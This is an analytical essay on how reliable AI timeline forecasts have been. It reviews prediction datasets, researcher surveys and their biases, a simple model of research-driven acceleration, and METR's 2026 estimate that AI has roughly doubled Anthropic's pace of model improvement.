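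Armstrong then reduced each timeline to one year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer of a group. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. With phrases such as "within thirty years", he had to guess whether the forecaster meant a range or a deadline. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes a cleaned-up version of the collection, points out that under these rules "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could produce dates 50 years apart, although the speakers probably meant nearly the same thing.

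### Why AI dates are hard to predict

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor predictions before they looked at any. Psychologists who study expert judgement find that its quality depends mainly on the task. Experts do well when the same problem comes up repeatedly, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they soon learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out the next day, while somebody who predicted in 1970 that AI would arrive by 2000 had to wait thirty years for a single result.

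Human-level AI had never been built, so forecasters had no earlier cases to learn from and no agreed list of the problems left to solve. Of ten features that help experts judge well, Armstrong and Sotala found that only one clearly applied to AI timelines: people expect some of the predictions to be wrong.

Even waiting may not provide the missing feedback. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined old forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them, because many were too vague to judge and the information needed to check others was hard to find.

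Forecasters can make their task easier by building a model, or by making short-term predictions that test their reasoning. Armstrong and Sotala were surprised by how few did so. Many argued that AI would arrive once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. That argument is sound only if the remaining work is what Armstrong and Sotala call *grind*, meaning steady effort and money. If AI also needs *insight*, meaning ideas that nobody has had yet, a hardware trend cannot show when it will arrive.

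Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They thought mathematicians could hardly estimate when someone would prove it, although its age suggested that a proof wasn't imminent. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code.

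Laplace's rule of succession, assuming one attempt a year since 1859, implies that a proof had about an 8% chance of arriving within 14 years of 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala's caution was reasonable. But the proof blurs their distinction between grind and insight. AI companies improved their models largely through grind, in the form of engineering and rising spending, and one of those models then helped to supply an insight. This may not work for every missing idea, but forecasters can no longer assume that only people can provide insight.

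### Twenty years away

The forecasters disagreed about the date as much as the theory suggested they would. Their predictions were commonly fifty years apart, which means many of them will be wrong by decades whenever AI arrives. Seven forecasters chose dates after 2100. Armstrong and colleagues reported in their 2014 follow-up that the standard deviation was 26 years without those seven.

The one pattern was that 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. A popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too distant to be proved wrong during the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer that range.

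I. J. Good's dates fit the pattern closely. Muehlhauser (2016) collected several of them in a study of the history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy. In 1959 Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build a really useful artificial brain within a century, and guessed that, if so, it would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". In 1962 his date was 16 years away, and in 1970 it was about 24.

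An unbiased forecaster's predicted date for AI can keep moving back. Someone who thinks AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always say that it has an even chance of arriving within 20 years. But that forecaster never changes the estimate in response to news about AI. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* treats predicted waits that stay the same length over time as some, but not strong, evidence that people aren't using information about the field.

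Armstrong and Sotala also looked at 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. The predicted waits for AI were distributed much as in the whole collection, so they suspected that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. AI Impacts found a flaw in this reasoning. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three of the 10-year ones, two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. The 10-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions, even though forecasters chose the same waits each time. If forecasters' habits stay the same, failed predictions should therefore have shorter waits than the rest. If they don't, those habits have probably changed.

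AI Impacts compared old and new predictions directly and found that those made before and after 2000 gave similar waits until AI. The exceptions were the six oldest, made before 1980. All six expected AI in less than 30 years, which was the median wait in the collection. This would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Armstrong and Sotala may therefore have been right that forecasters' habits had changed little since the 1980s, but the failed predictions were not evidence of it.

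### The Maes–Garreau law

Another popular explanation is that people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The idea goes back to a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some of her colleagues hoped to become immortal by copying their minds into computers. She compared the dates they had predicted for this with the years they would turn seventy. The two reportedly matched in every case, but Maes didn't keep the data.

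Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine turned her observation into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on the blog The Technium. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed something similar for other technologies. The law is that most favourable predictions about future technology will fall within the lifetime of the person making them. Kelly found little support for it when he collected predictions of the singularity. Only about half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, even though he assumed that everybody would live to 100.

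Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of their predictions. Of these, 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That is not much more than chance would produce. If the gaps between predicted date and expected death were spread evenly over 60 years, about a sixth would fall in that ten-year window.

Their test could detect only a tendency to predict dates near the end of the predictor's own life. A general wish to live to see AI should make older people predict shorter waits, because they have less time left. AI Impacts found almost no relationship between age and predicted wait in its version of the data (a correlation of −0.017). AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* adds that the law could still hold for mind uploading or the singularity, because those might directly save a person from dying, while human-level AI by itself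 would not.

### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. The two groups' other predicted dates looked similar too. They concluded that experts added nothing to predictions of AI timelines.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts found no column in Armstrong and Sotala's published data that recorded who was an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) explains that they had probably identified experts from a column recording how each forecaster had arrived at a date, where "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. Exactly 62 predictions had that label and 33 did not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that their finding was an error.

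The "expert" label appears to have meant that a prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgement, whether the forecaster's own or someone else's. An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on what researchers had told him counted as an expert. Good, Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups.

One of the supposed experts was Brad Darrach, a journalist who wrote about AI for *Life* magazine in 1970. His article quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser found that Minsky had vehemently denied saying this, and that the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald".

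Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the forecaster's field. "AGI researchers" here means people who work specifically on general AI.

| Forecasters | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People in different fields gave different dates, with AGI researchers and futurists the most optimistic. The groups are small, and only six of the predictions made since 2000 in the cleaned-up collection come from the "everyone else" group. Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except that one.

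Grace's correction doesn't change the wide disagreement among predictions or the result on lifetimes, because neither depends on who was classed as an expert. It does remove the evidence that experts and non-experts predict similar dates. But it doesn't show that experts are more accurate, since the groups may differ for reasons other than knowledge.

### The bias towards early dates

AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries from the collection and added some missing predictions, for a total of 65. Among predictions made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

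Knowledge or optimism might explain this gap. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI, and that those who think general AI is close are more likely to work on it. They would tend to give early dates even if they had learned nothing in their jobs. AI Impacts suggests that this could make AGI researchers' dates up to about two decades earlier than other AI researchers' dates.

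Early predictions are also more likely to be published, because someone who expects AI in ten years has a more urgent reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a century. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes how the people who gather predictions can make this bias worse. The original collection included Kurzweil's side of his Turing test bet with Mitch Kapor but not Kapor's, because "not by 2029" isn't a date for AI. It also used answers from a group who had apparently been choosing between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". Those who chose the first option were recorded as predicting AI in 70 years, and the rest were left out, including anyone who answered "never". AI Impacts thinks publication biases move the median date by less than a decade.

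Armstrong and colleagues concluded in 2014 that timeline predictions contain little useful information, but AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) considers them possibly still fairly informative, though less reliable than many other kinds of prediction. Its reason is that a group's combined forecast can be useful even when most of its members are far off. Combining forecasts works best when people make different mistakes, and many of these forecasters had a lot in common. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of the forecasts come from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

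The combined forecast looks better now than it did then. The median of Armstrong's dates was 2030, and it stayed there after AI Impacts cleaned up the data. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts of November 2026 are roughly right, 2030 will be close, or even slightly late. In that case, the AGI researchers will have been more accurate than their more cautious colleagues, even if they were too optimistic for bad reasons. Adding two decades to their dates to correct for optimism will have made those dates less accurate.

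### Lessons from Dartmouth and Dreyfus

In their 2014 follow-up, Armstrong and colleagues asked how a careful reader should have judged five famous predictions, including Kurzweil's, when they were made.

The oldest forecast was the plan for the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wanted ten people to work for two months on machines that could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems. The proposers included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's first mass-produced computer. They had divided the work sensibly and knew about many of the difficulties. Armstrong and colleagues think the proposal would have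 seemed the most reliable forecast available, but the problems took decades longer than it implied.

Armstrong and Sotala suggest that the researchers behind the Dartmouth proposal were used to solving hard problems with simple formal models, and assumed the same method would work for language and thought. When a model captured part of a concept, they mistakenly believed the rest would follow. The proposal also attributed slow progress mainly to a lack of good programs rather than to weak machines, although Rochester's computer had only about nine kilobytes of memory.

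The proposal also conjectured that AI was possible, because people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet completed any of the tasks it listed. Machines now use language fluently and help to build their successors, so the proposal was much more accurate about whether AI was possible than about when it would arrive. But engineers achieved this by training neural networks, one of the topics on the proposal's list, rather than by describing intelligence precisely. They still can't fully explain what those networks learned.

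In *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, Hubert Dreyfus predicted that the optimism of the time about AI would fade. He had noticed that AI researchers tended to have an early success, make grand claims and then run into unexpected difficulties. He also saw that ambiguity and context would make human language very hard for computers. Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in AI, but he was right to disagree with the field's experts on these points.

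He then suggested that computers might already be near their limits. He thought nobody could do anything that would lead directly to intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to consider machines that weren't digital. He was right about why existing methods would fail, but researchers later found new methods for digital computers that overcame many of the difficulties he had described.

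Some early researchers were less foolish than they look in hindsight. Muehlhauser cites Herbert Simon, another AI pioneer, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work and in face-to-face jobs. This makes his employment forecast more moderate, but his technical forecast was still decades too early.

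Armstrong and colleagues conclude that all five forecasters were overconfident and that models do better than intuition. The five predictions are weak evidence of overconfidence because they were chosen for their fame, and cautious forecasts rarely become famous. The claim about models has better support from other fields, where simple formulas often predict better than the experts who designed them. But even an explicit model fails if its assumptions are wrong, as von Foerster's population equation did.

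Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a model's assumptions by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the model would still have worked. Robin Hanson's pattern of accelerating growth does badly on this test. If Europe had lacked large coal reserves, for example, the industrial revolution might have come much later, changing the dates from which he projects the next speed-up. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, does much better because it has outlasted several changes of technology and seems to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe.

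## Surveys that ask AI researchers for a date

Armstrong and Sotala could study only the predictions that people had chosen to publish, and those tend towards early dates. A survey can put the same question to everyone in a defined group, including people who would not otherwise publish a prediction. It can also ask for probabilities and offer "never" as an answer. But the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded and who replies.

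### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 (31%) replied. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" and give the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

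| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 2070 |
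| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 2075 |

The AGI group's median was 2040, the same as the overall median, while the other three groups' medians were eight to ten years later. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that people who work on AGI may be predisposed to expect it early, and that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the field's leading experts.

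The "never" boxes are easy to misread. Someone who ticked "never" for 90% may still have thought that HLMI would probably come. The tick means only that the person's probability would never reach 90%, so they gave more than a 10% chance to HLMI never arriving. Of the 170 respondents, 28 (16.5%) ticked "never" for 90%, 7 (4.1%) for 50% and 2 (1.2%) for 10%. If they answered consistently, their probabilities of never were as follows:

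| Probability of never | Respondents |
|---|---|
| More than 90% | 2 |
| Between 50% and 90% | 5 |
| Between 10% and 50% | 21 |
| 10% or less | 142 |

About five-sixths of respondents therefore thought HLMI was at least 90% likely to arrive eventually. This roughly answers the question of "whether", but it depends on the assumption that scientific research continues. A person who expected a nuclear war to end research first could still have given HLMI a 90% chance by 2075.

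Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This hardly affects the date for a 50% chance, because only seven people answered "never". For a 90% chance, 28 people answered "never" and 142 named a year. If those 28 had been counted as later than any date, the median would have moved to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers.

Respondents to the same survey expressed much more doubt in answer to another question. Müller and Bostrom listed research approaches and asked which might contribute most to HLMI. About 30 people (17.8%) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who believed this should also have ticked "never" when the next question asked for the date of a 10% chance of HLMI, but only two people did. Some of the 30 may have been objecting to the list of methods or to the definition of HLMI, rather than rejecting HLMI outright.

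An earlier poll shows a similar effect. Müller and Bostrom obtained unpublished results from votes held at a 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting. Of 123 voters, 41% thought machines would never be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". On the same day, only 14% of 110 voters thought people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Someone who thought machines would lack just one human trait, such as a sense of humour, could answer "never" to the first question without giving the same answer to the second.

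Surveys also miss people who object to them. Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote talk at the philosophy conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 other people who had not replied, to find out whether they expected later dates. Only three answered, and they gave no sign of expecting later dates, but three people are too few to rule out a difference.

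### Thirteen years earlier in little more than a year

The largest series of surveys began in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports replies from 352 of 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all the questions that summer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a third round in October 2023, with 2,778 respondents who had published in six conferences and journals.

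In this series, HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a much higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions", and the difference could change the forecast date by decades. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of paid human tasks in 25 years, and 99% of them in 50 years.

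Grace and her colleagues also asked a separate group about *full automation of labour*, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both targets, they told respondents to consider only what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
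| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date for an even chance of HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then came 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey. Over the same two intervals, the date for full automation moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys, which probably explains much of the change. The 2023 survey also covered more conferences, but that probably explains little, because researchers from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else.

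Each of these dates is the year in which the average of the researchers' forecasts reached a 50% chance, not the median researcher's answer. Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves.

Grace and colleagues fitted gamma distributions, which always rise to 100% eventually. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 30% within 40. That researcher may well think HLMI will probably never arrive, but the fitted curve will still rise to 100%. When people answered "never" instead of giving a number of years, Grace and colleagues entered 100 million years. This is better than leaving those people out, as Müller and Bostrom did, because their doubts still count in the average for any date that matters. But the method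 still doesn't separately represent the probability that HLMI never arrives.

### Every task in 2047, every occupation in 2116

The 2023 survey's dates for HLMI and full automation are 69 years apart, although the two targets are nearly the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers could presumably do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 for one and 774 for the other, so no individual contradicted themselves.

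Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap, but suggest several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume nothing would seriously disrupt science. This can hardly be the whole explanation. The HLMI forecast reaches 50% in 2047, when the forecast for full automation is still below 20%. For disruption alone to explain this, researchers would have to think it more than 60% likely that something would seriously disrupt science before 2047.

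The order of the questions may matter more. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, most often a job in computing or mathematics. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought to mind obstacles that the abstract phrase "every task" did not. Some people may also have thought more about physical work, or about whether employers would replace their staff, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

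That instruction is easy to overlook. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute the later date to a definition that requires "economic deployment" as well as capability, but the survey's definition did not require deployment. According to the review, language models did most of the drafting, and people checked and revised the text.

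In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the individual answers from 2023. Many researchers were almost sure that full automation would not happen by 2080 or 2100, and many others were almost sure that it would. The average date of 2116 describes neither group's view. The average probability of full automation does not reach 80% until 2843, because so many researchers gave very low probabilities even for distant dates. Some of them may have thought that it would never happen.

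Adamczewski prefers to combine the two questions, treating them as versions of one. On his analysis, the median forecast gives machines a 20% chance of being able to do all human work by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Individual forecasts varied widely. For 2048, the middle half of the researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. They may not have realised how much they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked people how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% chose "a lot".

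Most readers hear only about the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for at least one of the two targets. Six gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and one gave both.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

For each question, Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents a probability and asked how many years it would take to reach it. They gave the other half a number of years and asked for the probability. The table shows the median answers from 2023, as Adamczewski reports them.

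| Target | Answers to "in how many years?" | Answers to "how likely?" |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Full automation | 10% chance in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Changing the form of the question doubled the estimated time until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from 20 years to 40. Grace and colleagues found the same ratio in their averaged curves, which gave 17 years for one version of the question and 34 for the other. They weighted the two versions equally because nobody knows which is more accurate. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between about 2040 and about 2057.

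The difference may come partly from the wording of the questions. A researcher asked when HLMI will have a 50% chance is likely to assume that the chance will eventually reach 50%, and to think only about the date. Someone asked for a probability can express doubt about whether HLMI will arrive by choosing a low number. Surveys have not tested this explanation directly, and people may also be poor at converting between dates and probabilities.

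The wording does not explain why forecasts got shorter between 2022 and 2023, since both surveys used both versions of the question. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

### What researchers expect after HLMI

The same surveys asked respondents how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technology will improve faster, including AI itself, and this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer in 2016, 2022 and 2023 was "about even chance", defined as 41–60%.

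Two further questions were about what would follow if HLMI existed. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 20% chance of an explosive acceleration of technology within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. For machines vastly better than humans, the figures were 10% within two years and 60% within 30.

Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would unquestionably lead to an intelligence explosion. AI researchers are much less sure. They think superintelligence could follow HLMI quickly but probably would not, and they give a 40% chance that it would take more than 30 years. These answers hardly changed between surveys, even though researchers' forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in 2023.

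The groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed disagreed more about how likely superintelligence was to follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than about when HLMI would arrive. The AGI researchers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2040, and the most-cited authors by 2050. But the AGI researchers thought superintelligence 90% likely within 30 years of HLMI, while the most-cited authors thought it only 50% likely, a difference that the combined median of 75% obscures.

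All of these figures assume that HLMI arrives, so they aren't forecasts of superintelligence by themselves. If HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and a 60% chance of being followed by vastly superhuman machines within the following 30 years, the chance of both is roughly 30%, half of what the 60% figure alone would suggest.

### Would scaling up current methods be enough?

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the report of a panel on the future of AI research. The panel had surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

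This result is about a method and gives neither a date for AGI nor a probability that AGI will never arrive. A researcher who expects AGI in five years, after one more important idea, could agree with the 76%, and so could one who thinks AGI is impossible. The result counts against forecasts that only extend the growth in computing power, because those depend on existing methods continuing to work.

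The term "current approaches" is also vague. AI companies have made language models larger, but they have also added new kinds of training, longer reasoning and software tools. Respondents might disagree about whether such a system is a scaled-up version of existing methods or something new, and if it reached AGI, both sides could believe they had been right.

### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, economists, other specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected in April and May of that year.

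The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert thought it 80% likely that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

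This format comes closer than the older surveys to separating "when" from "whether". The median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the 80% chance that it does by the 50% chance that it then arrives by 2050 gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because combining two medians may not match what any one expert believes. The remaining 20% covers AGI never arriving, AGI arriving after 2100, and AGI arriving but most panellists refusing to call it that.

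The panel's definition is easier to meet than the 2023 survey's HLMI because it leaves out physical work and allows both failure on a tenth of the tasks and a higher price. The experts had also seen another two and a half years of progress. Yet their date was no earlier than the survey's date of 2047, most likely because the two surveys reached different kinds of people, though the form of the questions may have contributed.

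### Who answers, and how soon the answers age

Dates vary greatly with who is asked. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that every forecast in their survey differed by a statistically significant amount depending on which conference the respondent attended. People at a meeting about human-level AI expected faster progress and were more certain about it. In the 2023 survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040.

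Low response rates can add further bias. Only 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part, although Grace and colleagues offered $50 and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting only people with strong views on the subject. They looked for signs that the respondents were unusual and found none large enough to change the results much. Their sample is therefore a much better guide than Müller and Bostrom's to what AI researchers think, though this doesn't show that AI researchers are the right people to ask. Fisher and Severini argue that forecasts of AGI depend on beliefs about history and technological change in general, so expertise should include more than technical knowledge.

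Survey results also go out of date quickly. Researchers answered the 2023 survey in October, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version two years later. In early 2026 the RAND review still called the 2023 survey the most recent large survey of experts. But AI Impacts had already questioned another 1,580 researchers in 2024, and titled its report *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

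Some of the answers from 2023 already look very dated. Respondents expected to wait 27 years before AI had an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those, and Alpöge proved it with Claude only three years later, as Williams reports. (The survey required the AI to work without further human help, so a proof found by a mathematician and an AI together may not strictly qualify.)

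An AI model nearly reached one of the 2026 panel's year-end forecasts before the survey closed. METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that experts had previously underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

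Asking the same people again at least shows whether they have changed their minds, since a change in the sample can't explain a shift in their answers. The institute asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040. At first, the superforecasters most often ranked it as the technology of the decade, like credit cards. Nine months later, they most often called it the technology of the century, like electricity.

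Researchers' views on how fast AI should advance may have changed too. In 2023, 35% of respondents thought that slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity, and 38% preferred faster progress. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. It matters for surveys that ask for dates because they tell respondents to assume no "major negative disruption" to science, and a researcher who would welcome a slowdown might not consider it negative. The published dates therefore don't show how many respondents allowed for a slowdown.

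## METR's 2026 measurement of how far AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic

In three surveys between 2016 and 2023, the median AI researcher thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was about as likely to be right as wrong. AI was doing little research at the time, so these answers were mostly guesses about a process nobody could observe. By 2026, AI was doing enough of the research at leading companies for outsiders to try to measure its effect. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI.

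A doubled pace of research could be the start of an intelligence explosion, or a one-time increase to a faster but steady rate. Which it is depends on whether better AI speeds up research more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down.

### The condition for acceleration

Let S be the quality of AI software and R the amount of research that goes into improving it. A simple model of progress is

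growth rate of S = c × R^a × S^(−b)

The growth rate is the yearly improvement as a share of S, and c is a constant. The exponent a describes how much extra research helps. If a is 0.6, twice as much research makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. This is because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and some experiments can't start until others finish. The exponent b describes how quickly the remaining problems get harder. If b is 0.5 and the software doubles in quality, the same amount of research then improves it about 0.7 times as fast.

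Now suppose AI does all the research, and software twice as good does twice as much of it. R is then proportional to S, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(a−b). Growth speeds up if a is larger than b, meaning a/b is above 1, and slows down if a/b is below 1. This ratio is the *returns to research effort*, the number of times the software doubles in quality for each doubling of the total research put into it.

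With a at 0.6 and b at 0.5, each doubling of quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If b is 0.7 instead, each doubling divides the growth rate by the same factor, and the next takes about 7% more time. The table shows both cases, with a first doubling of 12 months.

| | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort | 1.2 | 0.86 |
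| Second doubling | 11.2 months | 12.9 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 6 months | 24 months |
| Total time for the first ten doublings | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |

When b is 0.5, the doubling times add up to about 15 years, and the equation reaches infinity at that point. When b is 0.7, the software improves more and more slowly but never stops, and it still becomes a thousand times better within 14 years. Returns below 1 would therefore rule out an intelligence explosion in this model, but not superintelligence.

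The two cases look similar at first, because their second doublings differ by less than two months, a difference that noise in benchmark scores could easily hide.

The assumption that research rises in step with software quality also leaves out computing power, or compute. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a company can copy an AI researcher much faster than it can build a data centre. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

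labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here includes both human and AI work. If total research effort depends on labour and compute in these proportions, and compute is fixed, doubling the labour raises research effort by only about 46%. Returns of 1.2 would no longer be enough for acceleration if labour only kept pace with software quality, because 0.55 × 1.2 is 0.66. Labour would have to grow about 2.9-fold each time software quality doubled. With returns of 0.86, it would have to grow more than fourfold.

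Labour could grow that quickly for a while. A small improvement may turn a model that usually fails at a task into one that usually succeeds, and the company can then hand it the whole task. But the AIs doing the research also need chips to run on, so they compete with the experiments for compute.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR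 used mostly for data analysis.

The main published measure is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

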